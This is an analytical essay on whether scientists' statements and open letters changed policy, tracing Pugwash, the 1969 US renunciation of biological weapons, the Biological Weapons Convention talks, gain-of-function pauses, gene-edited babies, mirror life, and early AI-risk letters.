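The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates, warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. They also invited scientists to meet and assess the danger.

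Russell wanted signatories from both sides so that neither could dismiss the text as the other's propaganda. He partly succeeded. Leopold Infeld, a physicist in Poland, signed, as did Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist, after discussions with Russell in Paris, but nobody in the Soviet Union did. Albert Einstein had signed in April, a week before he died, so Russell could hardly change the wording afterwards. Joliot-Curie's reservations therefore went into notes to the text, along with one from the American geneticist Hermann Muller.

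Governments ignored the main request, but scientists could arrange the meeting themselves. In July 1957, 22 people from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Three of the participants were from the Soviet Union. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants spoke privately and as individuals, although the Soviet ones needed official permission to attend. Needing permission made them less independent, but it also meant some could report to people in power.

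In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to argue that these contacts affected Soviet policy. In one of his cases, American scientists told their Soviet colleagues in the 1960s that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet leaders found this hard to accept, and Premier Kosygin rejected it when American officials put it to him in 1967. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. Evangelista partly credits Soviet scientists who had taken the argument home. He also thinks the centralised Soviet system made it hard for an outsider's idea to reach the leadership, but easy for the leadership to adopt it once it did.

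The cost of missile defences and the American lead in technology could also explain the treaty, so it is uncertain how much the scientists contributed. Whatever influence they had came from years of private conversation, which the manifesto started.

Pugwash held a conference on chemical and biological weapons in 1959, and a study group later examined whether inspectors could check biological laboratories. These efforts kept some experts working on the subject when few governments cared about it. But little evidence connects this work to Nixon's decision, which resulted from a debate within the US government.

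### Petition and private advice before the 1969 renunciation

In the 1960s the United States stockpiled biological weapons and used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Twenty-two prominent scientists wrote to President Johnson about both kinds of weapon in September 1966. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, helped organise the letter. About 5,000 scientists had signed it by February 1967, including 17 Nobel laureates.

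| What the petitioners asked for | What had happened by early 1970 |
|---|---|
| A White House study of policy on chemical and biological weapons | Nixon's National Security Council carried one out in 1969 |
| An end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam | American forces were still using tear gas and herbicides |
| A declaration that the United States would not use chemical or biological weapons first | Nixon reaffirmed this for lethal chemicals, extended it to incapacitating ones, and gave up biological weapons entirely |

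Johnson made no such declaration, and the study began more than two years after the petition, under Nixon. He went further on biological weapons than the petitioners had asked but refused their most urgent request. If the petition had driven his decision, we would expect it to match their requests more closely.

Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, reconstructed the decision from declassified records and interviews in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). The review began with Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary. In April 1969 Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was worried about the weapons programmes and expected more criticism from Congress. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah in March 1968, and a television documentary in February 1969 had prompted Congressman Richard McCarthy to start asking questions. The petition may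 have helped make the subject controversial, but Laird would probably have been under pressure without it.

Meselson also appealed to the government more directly. He had spent the summer of 1963 at its arms control agency, and he knew Kissinger from Harvard. In September 1969 he sent Kissinger a paper urging the United States to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. He argued more generally that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. A panel of the president's science advisers had also recommended giving up biological weapons.

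Many officials had already reached similar conclusions. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and Laird did not think them worth keeping. Sea trials in the 1960s had suggested that they could affect large areas, so officials doubted that they would work less than they doubted that anyone would want to use them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind, but declassified records show that they were largely isolated by the time the National Security Council met on 18 November. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

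The Vietnam War also gave Nixon a political reason. He could make a gesture for peace without giving up much, by renouncing weapons his defence secretary didn't want while continuing to use tear gas and herbicides. Meselson opposed the use of both, but his access to Kissinger didn't get him what he wanted on either.

Nixon's smaller decision on toxins is better evidence of Meselson's influence. Nixon's earlier announcement had not settled what would happen to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and others proposed giving up those taken from living organisms but keeping those that chemists made. In January 1970, Meselson sent Kissinger a second paper, arguing that the United States had no need for toxins. In February, Nixon renounced all toxins, however they were produced.

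Process tracing therefore gives stronger evidence for the influence of private advice than for that of the petition. Kissinger had Meselson's arguments before both decisions, and the outcome on biological weapons matched them. However, the arms control agency and the science advisers were pushing for the same outcome, so we can't say that Nixon would have decided differently without Meselson. Scientists inside and close to the government seem to deserve credit for supplying good reasons for a decision that the defence secretary already favoured.

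### The 1972 convention and the Soviet programme

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons before Nixon acted, and presented a draft in July 1969. The Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to ban chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in March 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the text largely between themselves and submitted identical drafts that August. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

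The British draft had provided for United Nations investigations of alleged biological attacks. The final treaty instead allowed a state that suspected a violation to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and four other countries had a veto. American officials accepted this partly because the United States had already given up biological weapons and they thought the weapons had little military use.

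The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had helped to persuade the leadership that the new genetics could produce better weapons. Meselson had similar access to power in Washington and used it to argue against biological weapons.

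In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson considered this plausible for years and changed his mind only when he led an investigation there in the early 1990s. Even a leading expert could not tell from outside the country whether the Soviet Union was complying with the ban.

The ban changed practice in the United States, which destroyed its stocks, but not in the Soviet Union. Scientists could help get a rule written, but the treaty provided no way to check whether the Soviet government followed it.

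### How experts reach BWC meetings

The convention now has 189 member states, according to Fakti's *The New Danger*. States began negotiating a legally binding addition to it, including verification, in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. They tried again at the five-yearly review conference in 2022. GCSP, a Geneva policy centre, notes that allegations of weapons research prevented agreement on the usual article-by-article review, but the states set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification and advances in science.

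Outside experts mostly reach delegates through side events. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, published a programme for the August 2026 session that lists twelve side events, three of them with AI in the title. At one, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory briefed governments on the capabilities of current AI systems that are relevant to biological risk. NTI had also presented its forum's statement on AI and biology at a side event in 2025.

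Side events give only limited access to delegates. They took place at lunchtime or before the official sessions, which ran from 10:00 to 13:00 and from 15:00 to 18:00, and several overlapped with one another. Some delegations usually have only one person available, so many delegates must have missed the AI companies' briefing even if they were interested.

Experts can improve their chances by finding a government to host them. Panama and Peru organised a session on mirror life with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the United States and Germany held one on using AI to help implement the convention. The American interest predated that session. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already discussed an announcement that AI would support compliance, and suggested, for example, that AI could help detect unusual signs of genetic engineering.

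Written proposals also need a sponsor, because official working papers normally come from governments. Outside groups can still hand out their own papers, as Pugwash did at a meeting in August. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) describes this as the group's first return to such a meeting in a decade. Its note, written by specialists from five countries, called for stronger institutions, a verification system and a regular review of science.

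Scientists get the closest access by joining or advising a national delegation, since delegates can propose wording. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing member states to attend in August. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, who can write what they like, these experts presumably have to follow their government's position.

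UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, concluded from two August events that scientific advice has an effect only once somebody translates it for diplomats, for instance in short briefs. A long technical report with several hundred signatures would probably do badly by this standard.

### Consensus and the August 2026 session

The working group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. Its chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, described consensus as "a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with". Experts therefore need to persuade most governments and also avoid offending any that is willing to object alone.

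The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). It met again in February, but CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports only modest progress. At the August session, Meyer referred to recent reports of AI-designed viruses and warned that technology might advance faster than governments' ability to prevent its misuse. The warning didn't make the delegations noticeably more flexible.

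CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes how Meyer then wanted the full meeting to confirm paragraphs that delegates had agreed in private, but someone objected to the first one. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, but the United States was also an obstacle, because it opposed letting donors outside the membership, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for international cooperation. The next day, delegates had to work out whether "biannually" in a 2011 text meant twice a year or every two years.

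By the end, the secretariat counted 93.5% of the draft report as agreed, formally or informally. But governments can withdraw from every agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. The text not yet agreed also includes some of the hardest questions, such as restrictions on trade in biological materials and equipment, which some governments see as a security measure and others as unfair treatment.

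One of the main proposals would give scientists a permanent place in the convention's work. The 2022 conference proposed a mechanism to review science and technology, but left the working group to recommend how it should operate. In the current design, all member states could join a review group, while a smaller committee of experts would do much of the technical work. The experts would serve in a personal capacity, and the group would report to governments every year. Temporary groups could study particular topics.

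The design resembles a standing assessment panel more than an open letter, and it would have an audience waiting for its reports. But it would be only advisory, and each review conference would decide whether to renew its mandate, according to a United Nations transcript of the August meeting on the draft. Delegates also disagreed about how to select the experts and what to do if one hid a conflict of interest. Meyer postponed the question of whether the new bodies would need consensus. If they did, a government that disliked a scientific finding might be able to keep it out of a report.

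The mechanism doesn't exist yet, and it depends on a parallel mechanism for international cooperation because many governments treat the two as a package. UNODA lists the working group's final session for 7–11 December 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Meyer wants the conference to be able to put decisions into effect immediately, since otherwise some might wait until 2032.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was hopeful in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates had privately begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. It also points out that negotiators often make their last compromises just before a deadline, so slow progress in August doesn't prove that the talks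 in December will fail.

### The Tianjin guidelines

The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* of 2021 show how much a text can lose in this process. Their ten principles cover subjects such as training, research management and the sharing of results, and research institutions can adapt them for their own codes. The guidelines have no individual signatories, so they are a borderline case of an expert statement.

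Scholars at Tianjin University wrote a model code, which China and Pakistan submitted to the review conference in 2016. The university then revised it in workshops with Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. The InterAcademy Partnership (2022) reports that the groups worked in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. China's ambassador, Li Song, introduced the revised code at a BWC meeting in September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*.

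The guidelines had advantages that most open letters lack. Experts from rival powers had written them, two governments were sponsoring them, and they asked only for voluntary action. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference, China and Pakistan proposed that all members endorse them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reports that delegates from Brazil, Cuba, Pakistan, the Philippines and Russia spoke in favour of them at a side event there. The conference ended without endorsing them.

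In August 2026, the governments were still arguing about a sentence in the draft report that said they would "acknowledge" the guidelines. Iran preferred "take note of", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence. China replied that earlier drafts had said "endorse" and that it would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

Five years of official support have put the guidelines on the agenda and brought them close to a mention in a policy text. The dispute can hardly be about the burden on scientists, because the guidelines would have remained voluntary even with full endorsement. China's sponsorship got the guidelines into the meeting but may now be a reason for American officials to resist them, though the public record of the August session doesn't explain the American position. Universities can still use the guidelines while diplomacy moves slowly. The guidelines may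 have had more effect there, but checking would require comparing universities' codes from before and after 2021.

### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons realistic?

Some critics think politics won't allow the international agreement on AI and biological weapons that some experts want. Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published on 31 August, that such an agreement would need conditions that don't exist. The major powers would have to see the same threat, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they need to address it. To Lewis, China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States. He also wants few participants, which rules out the United Nations as a starting point, and would not let companies or other private groups negotiate as equals with governments.

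He also worries that China might use negotiations to slow American progress, and that inspectors would struggle to tell weapons work from ordinary biology, since even brewing equipment can be used for both. AI may help people design more sophisticated weapons, but in his view it doesn't make them easier to deliver or less likely to infect the attacker.

Lewis's view about participation is well supported. The two superpowers settled most of the 1972 text between themselves, and the August session shows how slowly a large group moves. The Soviet programme also supports his view that an agreement means little unless national leaders want it to work. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, likewise found that distrust over COVID-19 complicates talks between the United States and China on the misuse of AI, and considered military AI a more promising subject for talks.

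Lewis's claims about the weapons are weaker. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, but Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The risk of infecting one's own side also deters a government more than it deters a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive. *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue*, by Heslop and Keep, proposes that China and the United States begin their talks with AI systems that could help terrorists build biological or chemical weapons, since neither government wants that.

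The best reply to Lewis is that experts sometimes help to change political conditions. If Evangelista is right about missile defence, Soviet leaders came to share an American view of a danger partly because scientists had spent years explaining it to their colleagues. Lewis treats a shared view of the threat as a precondition for negotiations, but creating one may be among the most useful things experts can do. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published the day after his article, argues more modestly that outside groups can explain technical questions to delegations and help small ones take part.

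This reply doesn't justify a statement that simply demands a new treaty soon, because the Soviet leadership took years to change its mind about missile defence, and AI is developing much faster than missiles did. But Lewis is interested in what could supplement existing agreements such as the BWC, so his position and NTI's are closer than they first appear. Governments can also act without a treaty. Nixon gave up biological weapons without any promise from Moscow, and a country can require its own companies to screen DNA orders whether or not China does.

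## What followed when scientists called for a halt to research?

Scientists who call for a halt can stop their own experiments immediately, but they usually need help from funders to stop other people's. Since 2012, scientists have called for halts to three kinds of research: experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, the editing of human embryos to produce babies, and the creation of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

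### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Work that gives a pathogen new abilities is usually called gain-of-function research. Its supporters hope to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape or that somebody could copy it. The dispute became public when the NSABB, the US advisory board on dual-use research, asked the teams to leave key details out of their papers.

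In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they would stop this work on bird flu for 60 days. They wanted time to explain its benefits and to let governments review their rules. The pause lasted a year. When the signatories ended it, they said that anyone with American funding should wait until the US government had set conditions for the work. The health department set those conditions a month later.

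The pause held because the signatories ran the laboratories that did the work. They never suggested that the research shouldn't happen, and a short halt on their own terms suited them because it might prevent a longer one imposed by others.

Persuading other scientists to stop their research was harder. According to Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*, more than 50 researchers asked the president of the European Commission in December 2013 for a scientific briefing and a formal evaluation of the risks and benefits, but not for a halt. Europe did not impose a halt.

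Critics in the United States went further on 14 July 2014, when the Cambridge Working Group (2014) asked scientists to curtail the creation of new "potential pandemic pathogens" until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ones. The group's 18 founding members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and several former members of the NSABB. They suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

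Within weeks, 36 scientists issued a statement in reply. *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, lists Fouchier among the signatories. The group, Scientists for Science, was confident that researchers could work on dangerous pathogens safely and considered the work essential. It also said that the results are often unexpected and build up over time, so risk–benefit analyses are "difficult to assess accurately". This is a fair objection to the assessment the critics wanted, but if nobody can estimate the benefits, it is also hard to know that the riskiest experiments are essential.

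On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily and ordered an assessment of risks and benefits. The NIH initially halted 18 projects and soon exempted several.

### Did the statement or the accidents cause the 2014 pause?

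The statement came out three months before the funding pause, but also during a run of laboratory accidents. In June the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In early July officials announced that old vials of smallpox virus had turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 11 July the CDC admitted that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with dangerous bird flu, and closed two of its own laboratories. The working group published its statement three days later.

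The signatories began with these accidents, and CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* framed the statement largely around them. The signatories added that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported 727 losses or possible releases, or about two a week, but these led to only 11 known infections and no confirmed spread to anyone else. This record is only limited reassurance, because few of those pathogens spread as easily as flu.

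The White House also gave the accidents as its reason for the pause. It opened its October announcement by citing recent safety incidents at federal laboratories and presented the pause as part of the response. This is strong evidence that the accidents put laboratory safety on the government's agenda, and they would very likely have done so even if nobody had written a statement.

The accidents explain less about the form of the response. They were failures to kill a bacterium, keep track of old vials and keep two flu samples apart, and none involved gain-of-function research. The obvious remedies were inventories, inspections and better training, and the government ordered some of those as well. A halt to one kind of virus research until an assessment was complete was a different remedy, the one the working group had asked for in July.

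The accidents probably explain why the pause came when it did, and the critics probably shaped much of its content. How much the statement added to what the same critics had been arguing since 2011 is less clear. Some of them had sat on the government's advisory board, so officials could have taken the idea from them directly. The sequence fits Kingdon's theory well, because a proposal was already available when a series of accidents made officials want one.

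### From a funding pause to a funding ban

The assessment took until 2016. The NSABB then concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and the health department began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. It reviewed only a handful over the next few years and approved projects by Fouchier and Kawaoka. The critics had won a three-year pause and an assessment, but the lasting policy was closer to what their opponents wanted.

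| Date | US measure | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Oversight policy | Seven kinds of result, with 15 named agents | Review and a plan to reduce risks |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | No new funding |
| December 2017 | Health department framework | Enhancing potential pandemic pathogens | Review by the department before funding |
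| May 2024 | Combined policy | More agents, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Review by institutions and funders |
| July 2026 | Policy under executive order 14292 | Seven kinds of result, with any biological agent | No funding; review of borderline work |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed executive order 14292, which suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and required a replacement policy within 120 days. By then the dispute over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory had made the subject far more political than it had been in 2014. No evidence connects the order to any particular statement by scientists.

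The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of such research. The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, but only if the work could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". A single independent board will review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

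Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against this research, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he points out that most of the seven results appeared in the 2004 Fink report. The closer source is the 2012 oversight policy, whose list has almost the same wording. The Fink committee of scientists can therefore claim some influence on a policy text written 22 years later. But the committee wanted experts to review such experiments, whereas the new policy denies them funding.

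Some critics of gain-of-function research are uneasy about the resulting policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. A scientist studying how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug, for instance, has to judge in advance whether her work might meet both conditions. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the same reporters that the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories could hamper the response to future outbreaks.

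The policy has two large gaps. It does not ban privately funded research, although institutions that take federal money must report such work every year. Banning it would require a new law. The policy also does not cover purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Otherwise, a team can use AI to design a new agent, and the ban applies only once the team proposes to make one.

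So far the order has stopped projects without providing a way to restart them. Huxiu reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps such projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. It gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November, but another passage says 180 days, which would allow until mid-January. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still placed the policy under future changes and included no NIH guidance for it.

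### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any child born from it can pass the change on. A method called CRISPR, which biologists first described in 2012, made editing cheap and fairly easy. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies convened a summit in Washington to discuss it. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, chaired the twelve-member committee that wrote the closing statement. The committee also included Paul Berg and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR.

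The committee supported laboratory research but called it irresponsible to produce a gene-edited baby "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. It also wanted regulators to oversee any use, and said that no proposal yet met its criteria. Earlier that year, a group writing in *Nature* had called for a stricter limit, urging scientists not to edit human embryos even in the laboratory.

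Two weeks after the summit, Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A House committee had already put the ban into a spending bill that summer, so the ban did not originate with the summit.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The news broke just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, whose organisers condemned his work but also said it was time to define a responsible path toward clinical trials.

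### Did the 2015 wording leave room for He Jiankui?

When a rule is conditional, people can argue that they have met its conditions, and He Jiankui prepared such arguments. He published a set of ethical principles for editing embryos and cited a survey in which most Chinese respondents approved of using it against disease. The conditions had also become easier to meet. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies concluded that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight, and called for continuing public debate where the summit had called for consensus. Neither the report nor the summit statement named anyone with the authority to decide whether a scientist had met its conditions.

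On any ordinary reading, though, He Jiankui broke the 2015 terms. The committee had said no proposed use qualified. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a simple way to prevent infection at conception, so the edit met no serious medical need. A Chinese court later found that He's team had forged ethics documents, which suggests he knew he was breaking the rules.

The best evidence that the wording made little difference is that He Jiankui also ignored an unconditional ban. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos intended for reproduction, though the penalties were weak. Someone who disregarded his own government's ban would probably have disregarded one from a committee in Washington. He could use the wording to defend himself, but it seems unlikely to be why he went ahead.

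A more serious weakness was that the statement made no one responsible for acting when a scientist ignored it. Several American scientists knew beforehand of He's plans or the pregnancy. Some told him they disapproved, but none raised the alarm publicly.

In a March 2019 *Nature* article, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium. They included Berg and three other members of the 2015 committee. They wanted governments to forbid all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and established that its society broadly agreed. The director of the NIH supported them. Doudna, who did not sign, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium.

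The scandal is a better explanation for China's firm response than the letter. Officials had suspended He's research and opened an investigation within days of his announcement, months before the letter appeared. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has punished implanting an edited embryo with up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

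Russia is a better test of international advice. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, said he also planned to produce gene-edited babies. The next month the World Health Organization (WHO) said that regulators should not allow such work until countries had considered its implications. In October the Russian health ministry called it premature to issue permits and cited the WHO's position. Rebrikov has not announced any births. The WHO is an organisation of states, so this case does not show the influence of an expert statement, but its director was relying on an expert committee he had set up after He Jiankui's announcement.

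In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international halt to embryo editing. Their members treat patients with edits that children do not inherit, and they had an interest in distancing themselves from embryo editing because another scandal could damage their field. Most governments would have had to change little to comply. A survey published in 2020 had found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy already prohibited the practice, and none expressly permitted it. The organisations were probably addressing investors more than governments. By the end of 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

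### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each, and no organism with the opposite forms exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one. A mirror bacterium might escape the immune systems, viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, because these work by recognising the shapes of molecules.

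The authors worked out their case in private before they published it. Several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after doing their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had led a project on mirror cells with three other scientists, under a US National Science Foundation grant described in Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. Working in private probably helped, since it is easier to abandon a research goal before colleagues and journalists have taken sides.

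"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" asked scientists not to create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not real. It also asked funders to say they would not pay for attempts. This is a conditional rule, like the one on gene editing, but one scientist would find it hard to claim that he had met the condition, because he would have to overturn the accompanying 299-page technical report rather than cite an opinion poll. The paper supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to drugs that last longer in the body.

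Few people have defended making a mirror organism. John Glass, a synthetic biologist quoted in Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), believes "pretty much everyone" is against it. The main disagreement is over how far research toward one should go. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would let chemists make mirror drugs more easily, but it would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. Some scientists also think it is too early for a ban. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, Glickstein (2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away.

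Since the warning, a fund created to continue the discussion has held meetings at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and in Manchester, both in 2025. A third took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to a Russian-language news report, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. According to the same report, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, but British government advisers were less sure of the danger, because a mirror structure might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, but its recommendation does not bind member states.

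The most concrete result is a six-word footnote in the United States Government's July 2026 policy on pathogen research, which added the "creation of mirror organisms" to the work the government will not fund. This is stronger evidence of a statement's influence than anything that happened after the 2014 letter. The government had recently been paying for work toward a mirror cell. Its 2012 and 2024 policies and the 2025 executive order did not mention the subject. No accident had occurred that could have alarmed officials and scientists independently. Almost all of the recent concern about mirror life goes back to the warning in *Science*, though officials may have heard of the idea from advisers or think tanks.

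Mirror life is close to a case that could help choose between Haas and Kingdon, one in which experts agree but nothing has frightened the politicians. Haas would point to a united group of experts explaining a danger that officials had never considered. But officials added mirror life to a policy they were already rewriting because of the dispute over gain-of-function research, so the scientists were also lucky to find a policy window open, as Kingdon would expect.

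The footnote was also easy to accept, because it cancelled nothing that a powerful group wanted. No country had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to Huxiu. Mint calls the scientists' restraint a moratorium that has held, and Adamala and her colleagues did change their practice by giving up their own plans. But nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, so nobody has been able to break the moratorium by making one.

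### Commercial stakes, capable laboratories and control of funding

| | Dangerous pathogen research | Heritable gene editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial stakes | Low | Low in 2015; start-ups by 2025 | None in organisms; some in mirror molecules |
| Laboratories able to do it | A limited number with high containment | Many with skills in embryology and gene editing | None yet |
| Main sources of money | Governments | Universities, clinics and private investors | Governments and foundations |
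| What stopped the work | The researchers in 2012; the US funder in 2014 and 2025 | National laws, after the first births | The researchers; the US funder in 2026 |

Control of funding has the clearest effect. The US government could stop 18 virus projects in 2014 without passing a law, because it was paying for them. It could not do the same with embryo editing, because Congress has refused since 1996 to fund research that creates or destroys human embryos. American scientists who do such work already rely on other money, so the government has to act through the drug regulator. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own funds, so a threat to withdraw public grants would have been a weak deterrent.

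The more laboratories are capable of doing the research, the more people a statement has to persuade. In 2012, the 39 scientists who signed the flu statement accounted for most of the relevant research. In gene editing, thousands of scientists followed the 2015 statement, but one did not, and that was enough to produce the outcome the statement was meant to prevent. Mirror life involves the fewest people to persuade, but only while the research remains so difficult.

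Mint lists the absence of commercial money among five conditions for the restraint on mirror life, and suggests that restraint would have failed if any one had been missing. Three cases can't establish that, since several conditions changed together from one case to the next. Gene editing also shows that restraint can fail without much commercial money, because He Jiankui acted years before investors took a serious interest. Investors still make a halt harder to maintain, since they can replace grants that a government withholds and will want a return on their money. If drug companies come to depend on mirror ribosomes, scientists who want to stop short of a mirror cell could face a kind of opponent they did not have in 2024.

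## Did the open letters on AI risk change government policy?

The open letters on AI risk have affected what political leaders say about AI much more than what AI companies have to do. No government imposed the pause that signatories asked for in March 2023, and none has passed the ban on superintelligence that others asked for in October 2025. But within five months of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) releasing its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had both quoted it in major speeches.

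### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter within a month, publishing their own letter on 17 April 2023. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's statements but accepted its core message that rapid progress in AI called for significant political action. They did not support a pause, but they promised rules for very powerful AI and asked President Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit.

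This reply is good evidence that the letter got attention, but not that it changed the Act. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and member states had added provisions on general-purpose AI by December 2022. Parliament's two lead negotiators circulated draft obligations for such systems in mid-March, before the letter came out. The letter may still have helped them win support for the draft.

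In Britain, too, some of what people credit to the letters was already under way. The government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, on 13 March 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. CAIS released its one-sentence statement, signed by all three men, six days later.

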